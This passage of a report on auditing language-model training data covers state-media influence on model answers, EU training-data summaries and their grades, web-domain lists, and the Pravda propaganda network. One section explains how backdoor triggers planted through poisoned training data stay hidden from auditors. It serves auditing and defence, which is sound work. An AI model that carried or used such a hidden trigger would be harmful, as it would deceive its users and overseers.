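Study 1 involved no model. The researchers broke about 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX into runs of five words and measured their overlap with state articles on a scale from 0 to 1, counting 0.2 or more as a match. To test this cut-off, two research assistants read a sample of pairs. For pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3, one judged that 86% involved copying and the other 95%. Most matches were pages that contained some of the same passages as a state article, rather than reprints.

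The 3.1 million matches were 1.64% of the documents, compared with 0.13% for a collection of Chinese Wikipedia articles of about the same size. Documents about football or the weather matched state articles at roughly the overall rate, so the excess was in political text. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news domain, compared with 8% of all the Chinese documents. The researchers think both figures are probably too low because their list of sites is incomplete. The low share is consistent with official wording spreading to ordinary pages, which Brandon Stewart, one of the researchers, calls "recirculation" in Princeton SPIA's *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026).

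Study 2 tested commercial models and found completion rates of 3% to almost 10%. These rates don't estimate how much state media the models have memorised, because the study deliberately used frequent, distinctive phrases, which a model is most likely to memorise. The researchers also accepted near-copies, in which up to about 40% of the characters differed. For example, one state phrase describes countries that want to develop while keeping their independence. A model's version, in which the countries want to keep their "unique culture", counted as memorised. Two research assistants checked a sample of 110 pairs and found that the test became much less precise above the 40% limit.

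Many of the phrases are also stock formulas, such as "guided by Xi Jinping Thought", which appear on all kinds of Chinese pages. A model that completes one has probably trained on the state's wording, but not necessarily on a state newspaper. The researchers therefore tried three-sentence passages from articles that many newspapers had printed, and the models reproduced some of those too.

In Study 3, extra training on Chinese news made Llama 2 13b more favourable to China's government. The team chose this model partly because Meta had trained it on very little Chinese, so it had probably seen almost no Chinese state media. They gave each retrained version the same English training in answering questions, and GPT-4o judged the answers. The pro-government slant spread beyond simplified Chinese, most strongly to traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many characters, and therefore many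 tokens, with it.

The experiment probably exaggerates the effect. Models tend to be influenced more by what they train on last, and Llama was trained on the state news after everything else, whereas a company would mix it in with the rest of its data. The paper presents the result as evidence of a plausible mechanism and repeats the experiment with Llama 3.1.

Studies 4 to 6 needed only the models' answers. If state text mainly affects answers in the language it was written in, the same question should get a more favourable answer in Chinese than in English. In **Study 4**, the researchers asked each question in both languages and translated the answers so that judges could not tell the original language. An AI judge rated the Chinese answer as more favourable to China's leaders and institutions for 69% of questions to Claude Sonnet, 73% to GPT-3.5, 84% to GPT-4o and 88% to Claude Opus.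 The share was higher for the bigger model in each family. Human judges had reached a similar result for GPT-3.5. Asking in Chinese did not clearly make answers about the United States or Britain more favourable, but it did so for answers about Russia and North Korea with several of the models.

Study 5 replaced the researchers' questions with 822 real ones from a public collection of ChatGPT conversations and 130 from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. All the questions mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party, and the results showed the same pattern.

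Study 6 extended the comparison to 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of its national language, so one government's control of the media could plausibly shape most of the text in that language. Each model answered about 134 questions per country in the local language and in English. Where the press was less free, the local-language answers were more favourable to those in power than the English ones. In the countries with the freest press, the local-language answers were about as favourable as the English ones or slightly more critical. The models did not show this pattern when asked about the United States and China in the same languages, so they were not simply more positive in those languages.

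### How far the evidence goes

The studies that need only a model's answers show a slant but cannot identify its cause. Chinese web text may be more favourable to China for reasons other than state control, and companies may train their models differently in different languages. The link to state media comes from the first three studies, which were possible only because outsiders had published a large dataset and a model's weights. If every developer had kept its data and weights private, the auditors would have had only a correlation and a list of phrases that models can complete.

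Waight and colleagues accept much of this. They write that no single study is decisive because each has other possible explanations, but they argue that state influence best explains all six together. The two main limitations they mention are that their collection captures only part of what the state writes and almost none of its indirect effects, and that nobody can observe how a commercial model would behave if its developer had left the state text out. They also point out that a company could remove the difference between languages, for example by internally translating every question into English. An auditor who compared languages would then find no difference, even though the state's text might still influence the answers.

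Comparing a model's answers across languages would also miss a slant that appears in all of them. Solomon Messing, a co-author, reports on the site solomonmg that DeepSeek V4 Pro, from a Chinese company, strongly favours China's government in both Chinese and English. Chinese regulation of the company could explain this as easily as the model's training data could.

The models in the original paper were old by the time it appeared, so the team repeated the main tests on newer ones, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They report in Good Authority that the findings hold. According to Messing, the correlation between press freedom and favourable answers is now −0.89, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. Newer models also complete far more of the phrases, but part of that increase may come from changes in the method. The older models could write up to 64 tokens and the newer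 ones up to 256, according to *Memorization Evidence* (2026), and the researchers now look for the right ending anywhere in the answer. That gives the newer models more chances to match. The researchers tested state phrases and ordinary web phrases the same way, so the comparison between them is more reliable than the comparison between model generations.

Refusals complicate the newer country comparison as well. The original study judged refusals like any other answer, while the rerun left them out. *Cross-National Audit* (2026) reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6% of the questions and GPT-5.5 refused 2.5%. A model that refuses the most sensitive third of the questions may look more or less balanced than it is, and an auditor cannot tell which from the remaining answers.

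NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, asked popular chatbots about false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than search engines, according to *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026). This does not contradict the six studies, because a chatbot can reject an invented story about a government and still describe that government more kindly in one language than in another.

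### Why a hidden trigger usually stays hidden

The secret prompts that Bouaziz and colleagues planted are backdoors with a harmless purpose, and they show why an outsider would struggle to find a hostile one. Whoever planted the prompt can check a model for it with one question, but anyone else would have to guess it from about 10^1,200 possible sequences of 256 tokens. The models with these backdoors did as well as others on standard tests, so their ordinary behaviour would give an auditor no reason to search.

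A real attacker would probably choose a much shorter trigger, because people have to be able to type it or place it in a document. Even short triggers can take a long time to find by trying every possibility. The same vocabulary allows about 2.4 billion two-token triggers, which would take four weeks to test at 1,000 a second. Testing every three-token trigger at that rate would take nearly 3,800 years. A trigger can also be a topic, a date or a style of writing, which no list of short strings would contain.

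The auditor also has to notice when a trigger works. If a nonsense word makes a model write insecure code, an auditor who typed it into a question about cooking would see an ordinary recipe. To catch the backdoor, they would have to include the word in a request for code and then check the code for flaws.

With the weights, an auditor can calculate which changes to an input make a chosen output more likely, and follow those changes towards a trigger instead of trying inputs at random. But they first have to guess which output the attacker wanted. The search can also raise false alarms, because strange strings can make even a clean model behave badly. To tell a planted trigger from an accidental one, the auditor would again want a comparison model that was never trained on the poisoned data.

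An auditor can also try to get the model to recite memorised training data. If an attacker repeated the poisoned documents often enough, the model may recite parts of them, including the trigger. This could work against a simple attack, but it would fail against the method in *Winter Soldier*, because neither the secret prompt nor the response appears in the documents that teach it.

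## What do the published category summaries reveal?

OpenAI dated its summary for GPT-6 Astra 2 September 2026, the day before it released the model in the EU. Anthropic dated its summary for Claude Opus 5 23 July 2026, the day of release. Both companies filled in the EU template, and each summary is about seven pages long. An auditor can learn from them what kinds of sources the companies used and a few specific facts, such as the names of their crawlers. Common Crawl is the only dataset either company names, and neither identifies its licensors or any of the websites it crawled.

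### Two filings side by side

The table compares the answers that OpenAI and Anthropic gave to the same questions.

| Question in the template | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Content and size | Text, images, audio and video, all in the top size band | Text and images, both in the top size band |
| Languages | Multilingual, with "strong English coverage" | A wide range, with seven examples, including Chinese and Breton |
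| Large public datasets | Common Crawl | Common Crawl, plus unnamed datasets from GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites where developers share code and data |
| Licences from rightsholders | "Other" | Yes, for text and images |
| Crawler and period | GPTBot, about March 2013 to May 2026 | ClaudeBot, March 2024 to July 2026 |
| Most relevant domains | Kinds of site, such as patent repositories and "region-specific portals" | Kinds of site, such as maths sites, and endings such as .com and .org |
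| Users' conversations | Yes, from ChatGPT and Codex | Yes, from users who allow it, plus data from employees' use of internal models |
| Models that generated synthetic data | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and unnamed internal and third-party models | Unnamed language, vision and speech-to-text models, including unreleased Anthropic models |

Neither company gives the dates of the Common Crawl snapshots it used. Anyone can download Common Crawl's monthly snapshots, so if OpenAI had named the ones it used, a newspaper could check whether they contain its articles. Without the dates, the newspaper has to search 18 years of snapshots. If its site appears in none of them, OpenAI did not get the articles from Common Crawl, but if it appears in some, the newspaper learns only that OpenAI could have.

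The template also asks for the top 10% of crawled domains by name, but Anthropic and Google gave kinds of site instead. Anthropic mentioned .com, .org and .net, which cover a large part of the web. Google named the educational, government, legal and research sectors for its open model Gemma 4. NVIDIA left the field blank for Nemotron Nano v2 12B VL, a model that handles text, images and video.

In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), the AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, reported on 7 August that no provider had named the specific websites it crawled. There is no sign that a large provider has done so since. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra, filed almost four weeks after the report, doesn't name them either.

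Some answers are easy to misread. OpenAI answered "no" when asked if it had trained GPT-6 Astra on users' interactions with that model, but "yes" when asked about its other products, naming ChatGPT and Codex. The "no" is probably literally true, because the public had not yet used GPT-6 Astra. But someone who read only the first answer might conclude that OpenAI does not train on chats. On licensing, OpenAI ticked "Other" and explained that its partnerships "may include" the right to display content or access to archives. A journalist cannot tell from this whether their newspaper has licensed its articles for training.

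Two other answers leave the origin of some data unclear. OpenAI says its crawled data goes back to about March 2013, more than two years before the company was founded. The oldest pages may come from someone else's crawl, or the date may refer to when the pages were written. Anthropic marks audio as "not applicable" but lists speech-to-text models as a source of synthetic data. Some of the training text therefore probably began as recorded speech, but Anthropic does not say whose speech it was.

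### What a fuller filing looks like

The Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) covers Apertus 1.5, part of a family of open models. It gives the size of the text data as 17 trillion tokens, although the template only requires a size range. It names 18 large public datasets for text, audio and images, nearly all with links and licences. It also links to a full list of the pretraining datasets and to the code that prepared them, but some of the code for the new version had not yet been released. The developers state that they used no licensed, private or user data.

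An auditor can follow the links and search the datasets, so in practice this category summary gives the auditor close to full access. To find out what remained after filtering, they would have to run the published code. The summary still has gaps, because the Swiss team answered only "yes" when asked if it had used crawlers, and did the same for synthetic data.

The French company Pleias has the highest grade in the lab's index for its filing on two small models, Baguettotron and Monad. Pleias' *SYNTH* reports that the company trained both on fewer than 200 billion tokens from one synthetic dataset. A provider with a single source can describe it easily.

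NVIDIA's filing names the six DeepSeek and Qwen models that generated its synthetic data, which is more than Anthropic discloses. It also lists public datasets in an appendix, but 31 of the 52 entries repeat the same two sources, a repository of scientific papers and Wikimedia.

Researchers disagree about why the largest companies disclose less. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, argue that if small open-source teams can complete the form, well-funded companies can too. The small teams' example shows the form is manageable, but open developers rely mainly on public datasets and have less to hide. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, points out that copyright lawsuits give companies a reason to be vague.

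Another explanation, from Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025), is that the major developers all train on roughly the same public text, so honest domain lists would look nearly identical and reveal no trade secrets. On this view, each company is waiting for another to go first, and none wants to make the similarity obvious. Nobody can test this until at least two of them publish their lists.

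### Grading the summaries

The AI Accountability Lab has the most systematic evidence on the quality of the filings. Blankvoort and colleagues divided the template into 242 items, so that a provider's name and contact details, for example, count separately. An evaluator scores each item that applies to the model as 0, 0.5 or 1 and weights the score by the item's importance. The weighted scores produce one grade for *transparency* (whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct) and another for *usefulness* (whether the people affected can find, understand and act on it).

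Researchers at the AI Accountability Lab found five summaries in January 2026, including a Microsoft document that they assessed because it resembled the template. They found none from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral or xAI. By August they had found 39, with an average grade of C for transparency and C− to D for usefulness, and thought 20 were missing. In December, the lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries and 46 missing ones. Of the 64 it had graded, none from those six companies scored higher than C+ for transparency or usefulness.

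The scores for individual models show where each model loses points. They come from Blankvoort and colleagues and three of the lab's evaluation pages, *Apertus v1.5* (2026), *Claude Opus 5* (2026) and *GPT-5.5* (2026).

| Model | Transparency | Usefulness | Usefulness of the section on crawled data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus, first version | 92.9% (A) | 97.1% (A+) | Not applicable |
| SmolLM3 (Hugging Face) | 82.5% (B+) | 86.0% (B+) | Not applicable |
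| GPT-5.5 | 67.6% (C+) | 47.5% (D+) | 24.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.5% (C) | 48.9% (D+) | 24.1% |
| Apertus 1.5, in August | 54.2% (C) | 61.0% (C+) | 0% |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | 33.3% (D) | 24.5% (F) | 0% |

These grades measure how well a provider completed the form, not how much an auditor can learn from it. Apertus 1.5 dropped from an A to a C almost entirely because its developers said they had used crawlers and then left the rest of that section blank. If they had answered "no", the section would have received full marks. Apertus 1.5 has a B+ and an A+ in the December index, which suggests its developers have since corrected the section. Bria AI, which trains its image models only on licensed data, scored 87% and 95% in January because the template requires so little detail about licences.

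The grades also don't show whether a summary is true. The evaluators could not see any company's data, so the "correctness" score for GPT-5.5 depends on things like the date format. The lab counts optional fields as required, so a provider could meet its legal duty and still lose points. Gahntz, one of the three researchers, leads AI policy work at Mozilla, which had lobbied for a stricter template. But readers can easily confirm the main complaint, that providers do not name their crawled domains, by reading the filings. Orr also cites Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which found in December 2025 that training data was among the least transparent aspects of AI models.

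The count of missing summaries is less certain, and the lab calls it preliminary. It includes 14 models from Google, six from Anthropic and four from OpenAI. Some of these models may be covered by summaries for related models. Google published one document for the whole Gemini 3 Pro family, and OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra also covers later releases in that model's "lifecycle". The lab counts the summary for GPT-5.6 Sol as missing because OpenAI had filed one only for the related GPT-5.6 Luna. An outsider cannot easily tell whether OpenAI broke the rules or considers the two to be one model.

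### What providers and the AI Office have done

In January 2026, Google and OpenAI told the news site Euractiv that they were still working out what the rules required, and Mistral did not respond. The summaries appeared only as enforcement approached. Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, but the first version of its *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) is dated 2 July 2026. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July, three days before the AI Office gained its powers. In August the lab could find a summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax, but by December it also had summaries from ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent.

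The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told Euractiv that officials had asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission contacted developers who had not published the training data form or had ignored informal questions. A company that does not answer can receive a second request and then a fine.

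Virkkunen did not name the companies. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately respond when Euractiv asked whether the Commission had contacted them. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described a case about incidents at AI labs, not training data. In December, the lab's website still described the AI Office as investigating the summaries.

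The AI Office will have to decide whether providers can list kinds of site instead of domain names. The form asks for a "summary" of the most relevant domain names, which the Commission's instructions explain means listing the top 10%. Companies could argue that the word "summary" allows a less specific answer, but the instructions make that argument look weak. If the AI Office accepts vague answers anyway, other providers will have little reason to give better ones.

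### What an auditor can do with a category summary

An auditor's simplest check is whether a provider has published a summary. This takes no technical skill, although finding the documents can be slow. The lab found OpenAI's summaries through a general help page about the AI Act, separate from its model documentation. Anyone who believes a provider has failed to publish a summary can use the AI Office's complaint channel.

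A website owner can also use the crawler names in robots.txt to ask GPTBot or ClaudeBot to stay away. OpenAI says it also applies these opt-outs, where available, to public datasets that contain the site. Anthropic does not say this in its filing, so blocking ClaudeBot may not keep a site's pages out of Claude's training data if they are in Common Crawl. An opt-out also does not cover copies on other websites. The Swiss team removed every site that had blocked common AI crawlers by January 2025, even from crawls going back to 2013. In August, the lab found that Mistral had not named its crawler, which makes it hard to block.

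Users can learn from the summaries whether a company trains on their conversations, and then change their settings. Researchers can track the use of other models' output in training. NVIDIA's summary lists synthetic data from DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models that may pass on a pro-government slant. Much of NVIDIA's synthetic data may have nothing to do with politics, but an auditor studying state influence at least knows which models to test.

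An auditor can also compare a filing with public allegations. Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025, alleging that it had scraped users' comments to train Claude. Anthropic's filing for Claude Opus 5 does not mention Reddit or any kind of discussion site. The omission is a reason to ask questions, but it does not prove the filing false, because Anthropic only says what its crawled data "includes" and the lawsuit predates the model.

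The lab found wording like this throughout the filings, such as data collected "up to" a date or filters that a company "may" use. A definite "no" is much more useful because such vague wording is almost impossible to contradict. For example, if Bria's model reproduced an image that its owner had never licensed, that would cast doubt on Bria's statement that it uses only licensed data.

### Why the three harms stay hidden

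Even if a provider described every kind of source honestly, a novelist would not know whether it had used their book. Anthropic's phrase "acquired physical texts" suggests printed books but doesn't include titles or a number. The category "document sharing sites" could include an uploaded copy of the novel, or only slides and manuals. OpenAI says it uses the US Trade Representative's list of notorious piracy markets as "a signal" when it excludes websites. An author can look up that list but can't look up which sites OpenAI removed or whether a copy of the book remained elsewhere.

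State media would be just as hard to find. A government newspaper might fall under OpenAI's "government and institutional" content or its "region-specific portals", which could also include tax forms and local weather. Even if a company listed "state-owned news sites", an auditor would not know how much text they supplied or in which languages. Waight and colleagues found that official wording also spreads to ordinary pages, and an honest description of the sources would not identify those pages.

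Orr also points out that we don't know how companies' crawlers find pages or decide which to collect first. Research on web crawlers suggests that these choices can favour older, well-linked, English-language institutional sources. A powerful institution could therefore gain influence through a crawler's ordinary settings, and a list of source types would not show it.

Category summaries are least useful for finding poisoned data. Adding a poisoned web page to Common Crawl or a poisoned file to GitHub would not change the description of either source. A hundred poisoned pages of 1,000 tokens each would make up one part in 100 million of a 10-trillion-token corpus. An auditor can identify routes that an attacker might use, such as public code or user feedback, but most large models share these routes.

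Naming datasets does help after someone else has found poisoned data. If researchers discovered malicious documents in one of the 18 public datasets that the Swiss team lists for Apertus, its users would know that the model might be affected. Users of Claude could not tell, because Anthropic does not name the datasets it took from GitHub and Hugging Face.

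## What would a list of web domains reveal?

No large provider has named the websites it crawled, so the best evidence of what a domain list could reveal comes from open datasets, which record the web address of every page. Researchers and journalists have searched these datasets for state media, pirate sites and propaganda.

### Matching state media by address

*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* reports the most thorough search so far. It starts from State Media Monitor, a database that grades media companies by who funds, owns and edits them. The database does not give web addresses in a consistent form, so the team had a language model suggest one for each newspaper or channel and checked the suggestions by hand, which produced 1,183 addresses for 640 outlets. The team then extracted every page with a matching address from two open datasets made from Common Crawl: FineWeb, which holds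 more than 15 trillion tokens of English, and FineWeb-2, which covers other languages.

The result, a public dataset called WorldStateMedia, contains 118 million articles, or 58 million without repeats. The repeats exist because FineWeb was deduplicated within each Common Crawl snapshot but not across snapshots. Training a model on all of FineWeb would therefore include some state articles several times.

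Outlets under state editorial control supplied 39% of the English state media pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025. Independent public broadcasters, such as the BBC, supplied the rest. The controlled outlets' share rose mostly because independent outlets nearly disappeared from the dataset. State media of both kinds fell from 0.36% of all English pages in 2013 to 0.19% in 2025. Within that total, controlled outlets rose from about 0.14% of all English pages to about 0.18%, while independent ones fell from about 0.22% to about 0.01%.

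The team attributes the sharp change since 2024 to publishers blocking web crawlers. Longpre, Mahari and colleagues had already measured the start of this trend in *Consent in Crisis* (2024) by checking the robots.txt files of the largest sites in three open datasets. In April 2024, nearly 45% of the news text came from sites that fully blocked at least one crawler used for AI training, up from 3% a year earlier.

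The percentages also depend on how State Media Monitor grades each outlet. In 2025 its editors reclassified the US Agency for Global Media, which runs Voice of America, as state-controlled. Under the earlier grades, all US state media pages would count as independent, but now 58% of the English ones count as controlled. The team applied the 2025 grades to every year. With the 2022 grades, the controlled share still rises, from 33% to 82%.

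State media make up a much larger share of the pages in languages with little text online. They supplied 17.8% of the Uyghur pages, 8.3% of the Turkmen and 7.8% of the Belarusian. A high share is not necessarily a sign of propaganda, since all the state media pages in Norwegian Nynorsk (7.7%) and Māori (6.8%) came from independent broadcasters. In Uyghur, controlled outlets supplied 58.5% of the state media pages, and ungraded outlets supplied the rest.

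The team could calculate these shares because FineWeb records the address and text of each page. An auditor with only the domain names that the EU form requires could check which of the 1,183 addresses appear, but could not calculate the 93% or 17.8% shares.

An auditor can still use the domain names to decide what to read. The team compared articles from controlled Russian and Ukrainian outlets and found 215,984 in English from Russia and 4,066 from Ukraine. More than 1,100 of the 1,476 topics in these articles appeared only on the Russian side. Both sides covered Crimea, but one Russian article said that the peninsula "rejoined Russia", while a Ukrainian one said that Russia had annexed it. Training a model on this English text would expose it to the Russian account far more often.

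### A public ranking of C4

In *Inside the secret list of websites* (2023), The Washington Post used a published list to rank the sites in C4, a dataset that Google made from a single Common Crawl snapshot. The ranking included the Russian state outlet RT, a site for pirated e-books, and at least 27 other sites that the US government had identified as markets for piracy and counterfeits.

Storybench's *How The Washington Post uncovered the sources* describes how the reporters analysed the domains in C4. Google did not offer C4 for download, but the Allen Institute for AI had recreated it and gave them the top 1,000 domains. When they found that these held only 8% of the tokens, they asked for all 15.7 million. The analytics firm Similarweb helped them categorise about 10 million, but they could not categorise the rest, often because the sites no longer existed. After finding their own personal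 websites in the data, they built a search tool so readers could look for theirs.

The programmer Simon Willison looked up his own site in C4 and found that it ranked 106,649th, with 189,767 tokens, or 0.0001% of the total (Willison, 2023). That is about as much text as two books, but a list of the top 1,000 sites would have left out his site.

A list of domains helps a novelist less than a blogger, because a novelist who finds a pirate site on it still has to find out whether the site carried their book when the crawler visited, and the authorities may have shut the site down since. But outsiders could use a full list to check some of what developers say, such as OpenAI's statement that it consults the US government's piracy list when it excludes websites.

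### How much text a list covers

A list can cover most of the text in a dataset and still leave out most of the sites. Suppose a dataset draws on 15 million domains and the amount of text falls in proportion to rank, so that the second-largest site has half as much as the largest and the third has a third as much. The total for the top *n* sites is then proportional to

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n* ≈ ln *n* + 0.577

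If the amount of text from each site is inversely proportional to the site's rank by size, a group's share of the text can be estimated by adding up 1/rank for its sites. The sum is about 17.1 for all 15 million sites, 14.8 for the top 10% (1.5 million sites), and 7.5 for the top 1,000. A list of the top 10% would therefore cover about 87% of the text, and a list of the top 1,000 would cover about 44%. The 10% list would still leave 13.5 million sites unnamed, and their owners could not tell from it whether the developer used their pages.

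The formula is only an illustration, and real datasets are less concentrated than it predicts. The top 1,000 sites in C4 hold 8% of the text, compared with the predicted 44%. Hugging Face's *EU Training Data Transparency* gives figures for an earlier release of FineWeb, which had 4 million domains. The table compares those figures with the formula's predictions for the same number of domains.

| Length of list | Share of FineWeb's pages | Share if size falls as 1/rank |
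|---|---|---|
| 100 sites | 5% | 33% |
| 1,000 sites | 13% | 47% |
| 10,000 sites | 28% | 62% |

On a gentler curve, where size falls as 1/rank^0.75, the top 1,000 sites would hold close to the 8% of text that they hold in C4. The top 10% of sites would then hold about 56% of the text, so a list of them would leave out nearly half. This estimate is rough because it rests on a single measurement, and FineWeb is somewhat more concentrated than C4. Still, it suggests that a short list, such as the 1,000 names that EU rules accept from some smaller firms, could cover very little of the text.

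### Large and small sites differ

Longpre and colleagues compared the largest sites with a random sample, which can help show whether the named sites are a fair guide to the rest. They combined the top 2,000 domains from each of three open datasets, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, and drew the random sample from the 10 million domains that all three have in common. Paid annotators then labelled each site's purpose, sometimes with more than one label.

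| Kind of site | Among the largest sites | In the random sample | Estimated share of C4's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 50.0% | 5.3% | 11.5% |
| Organisation or personal site | 12.7% | 71.2% | 48.5% |
| Blog | 3.9% | 15.1% | 23.2% |
| Encyclopedia or database | 11.1% | 0.4% | 3.5% |

News supplied roughly an eighth of C4's text, but half the names at the top of the list are newspapers and magazines, so someone who read only those names would overestimate its share. Some of the estimates in the last column are imprecise. The share for blogs, for example, could be from about 12% to 35%.

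A list of the largest domains would be useful to newspapers, which are often among them, but of little use to bloggers, small charities and shop owners, even though sites like theirs supply most of the text. Large sites are also far more likely to have paywalls (24.6%, compared with 1.6% in the random sample), so the publishers most likely to appear on such a list are often those that already charge for their work.

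The same is true of state influence. Russia's RT and China's Xinhua would probably appear on a list of the largest sites, but a state-run provincial newspaper might be too small, especially if it publishes in a language with little text online. Ranking sites separately for each language would show far more of these outlets than a single ranking for the whole dataset.

### Copied text and other people's platforms

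A domain list shows where a crawler found a text, which may not be where the text first appeared. Only 12% of the matches to official wording that Waight and colleagues found in CulturaX came from a known government or news site, so a search by address would have flagged about 0.2% of the Chinese documents instead of 1.64%. WorldStateMedia searched FineWeb-2 by address and also found 0.2% for Chinese. The datasets and outlet lists differ, so the agreement may be partly luck, but both results suggest that a search by address misses most of the official wording.

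Russian state media spread in a similar way. For *The Russian Propaganda Nesting Doll* (2024), the Alliance for Securing Democracy used a text-matching tool to search other websites for more than 1,500 RT articles from 2023. It found RT content on roughly 400 domains, including mirror sites, news aggregators and fake local newspapers. An auditor who searched a domain list for rt.com would find the original site but miss the copies. The auditor could also search for those 400 domains, but only because someone had already identified them by comparing texts.

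Even a long list of suspect sites misses many propaganda pages. In *SWARM*, Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues (2026) collected 2,183 search results in nine languages on topics such as the effect of sanctions on Europe. Trained readers judged whether each page supported a common Russian propaganda narrative, and 388 did. The researchers then merged four public lists of propaganda sites. The combined list caught 35% of those 388 pages, and more than half of the pages it flagged did not support the narrative.

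Most of the pages it missed (69%) were on the sites of mainstream news outlets, governments, international organisations or fact-checkers. One was a commentary in the German daily *taz* arguing that sanctions hurt Europe more than Russia. A writer can reach that conclusion independently, so the commentary doesn't make *taz* a channel for the Russian state. These results therefore measure how widely a narrative has spread, and an auditor would need other evidence to show that a state had spread it. The readers' judgements were also only moderately consistent.

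Domains also reveal little about text from platforms that host many people's work, because they identify only the host. A list of domains wouldn't help a blogger find their own posts or an auditor find malicious code on GitHub. Longpre and colleagues estimate, with wide margins of error, that sites made up mainly of users' contributions, such as forums and blog hosts, supply 28% of C4's text, 40% of RefinedWeb's and 37% of Dolma's.

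### The Pravda network as a test

The Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites, should be easy to spot in a list of web domains because investigators have already published its addresses. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) puts the number of sites at about 150. They publish nothing original and instead repost material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. NewsGuard counts 3.6 million articles in 2024 and believes that the network's real audience is AI models.

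*Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), reports that Common Crawl held 37 articles from the English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. Anyone who knows the site's address can repeat this check, which gives developers who rely on Common Crawl an early warning. Forty thousand pages are still very few in an archive that adds roughly two billion pages with each release. DFRLab says they will almost certainly skew future models on matters concerning Russian foreign policy, but it could not test this because the model it used, Llama 3.1 405B, was trained on data that ends in December 2023.

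The lab's checks of some older sites also show how little a listed domain can reveal about a model's training. In 2023, Common Crawl archived nearly 10,000 pages from Reliable Russian News, part of another Russian operation, but the lab could not get the model to reproduce any of them. Meta may have filtered them out, or the model may have trained on them without memorising them. The model did complete an RT article about supposed US biological laboratories in Ukraine almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times in 2023.

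Some sites in Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public relations firms, had pages in Common Crawl with no article text, because the text appears only after a browser runs the page's code and Common Crawl's crawler does not run it. A list of the archive's domains would include these sites even though they contributed almost nothing to it.

Lists of suspect domains can also be wrong. In *The Digital Poisoners*, Brandizzi checked 29.1 billion Common Crawl documents against a list of 306 domains that he associated with the network. He found almost 2 million matching documents from 2024, but also 3,783 from 2013, long before the English-language site existed. About two-thirds of the matches were in Ukrainian or Slovak. Established newspapers in both languages also have "Pravda" in their names, so the list probably included ordinary journalism. Brandizzi judged only 2.68% of the matching documents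 to be hardcore propaganda.

This could also explain one of Brandizzi's stranger results. In an NVIDIA dataset, he found 30 matches per million documents in the high-quality part and 2 per million in the low-quality part. He suggests that filters struggle to recognise subtle propaganda, but a good filter would also be expected to keep the matches if many of them were real newspapers.

### Does the network change what chatbots say?

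The best-known evidence is NewsGuard's *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025), which reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time. According to The Decoder, the test covered 15 false stories, and the chatbots debunked them in 48.2% of answers and gave no clear verdict in 18.2%.

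Researchers from the universities of Manchester and Bern found much less. In *LLMs grooming or data voids* (2025), they asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions each, four times in each of two cities. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Only 4 of those 34 used the site to support the claim, and most of the others warned that it was unverified or linked to disinformation.

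The choice of questions probably explains much of the gap. All 34 citations came in answers to narrow questions about details that mainstream media had not covered. The researchers therefore blame *data voids*, topics with so little reliable information that a chatbot uses whatever its search finds. They criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions, for choosing obscure ones, and for counting answers that flagged a claim as false together with answers that repeated it. Riddle also attributes the disagreement mainly to method.

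The Manchester and Bern study is small, and all its questions were in English, where reliable sources are easiest to find. Its distinction between manipulation and data voids is also blurry, because a propagandist can look for a void and fill it. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) cites earlier research suggesting that hostile states may be doing this. The Manchester and Bern study still gives good reason to doubt that a third of ordinary answers about Russia repeat the network's claims.

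Both tests used chatbots that can search the web, so neither shows whether Pravda articles were in the training data. Search results alone can affect answers. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* gave four models articles from one country's state media and asked them who owned disputed territories. The answers moved towards that country's claims, most strongly when the articles were in English. A list of training domains would not show which sites a chatbot looks up while answering, so it could not settle the dispute between NewsGuard and the academics.

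The network's material also reaches sites that auditors would be unlikely to flag. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) reports 1,907 links to 162 of the network's sites on 1,672 Wikipedia pages in 44 languages. If a Wikipedia article repeats a claim from one of those links, a domain list would show only wikipedia.org.

### Filtering by domain: TildeOpen

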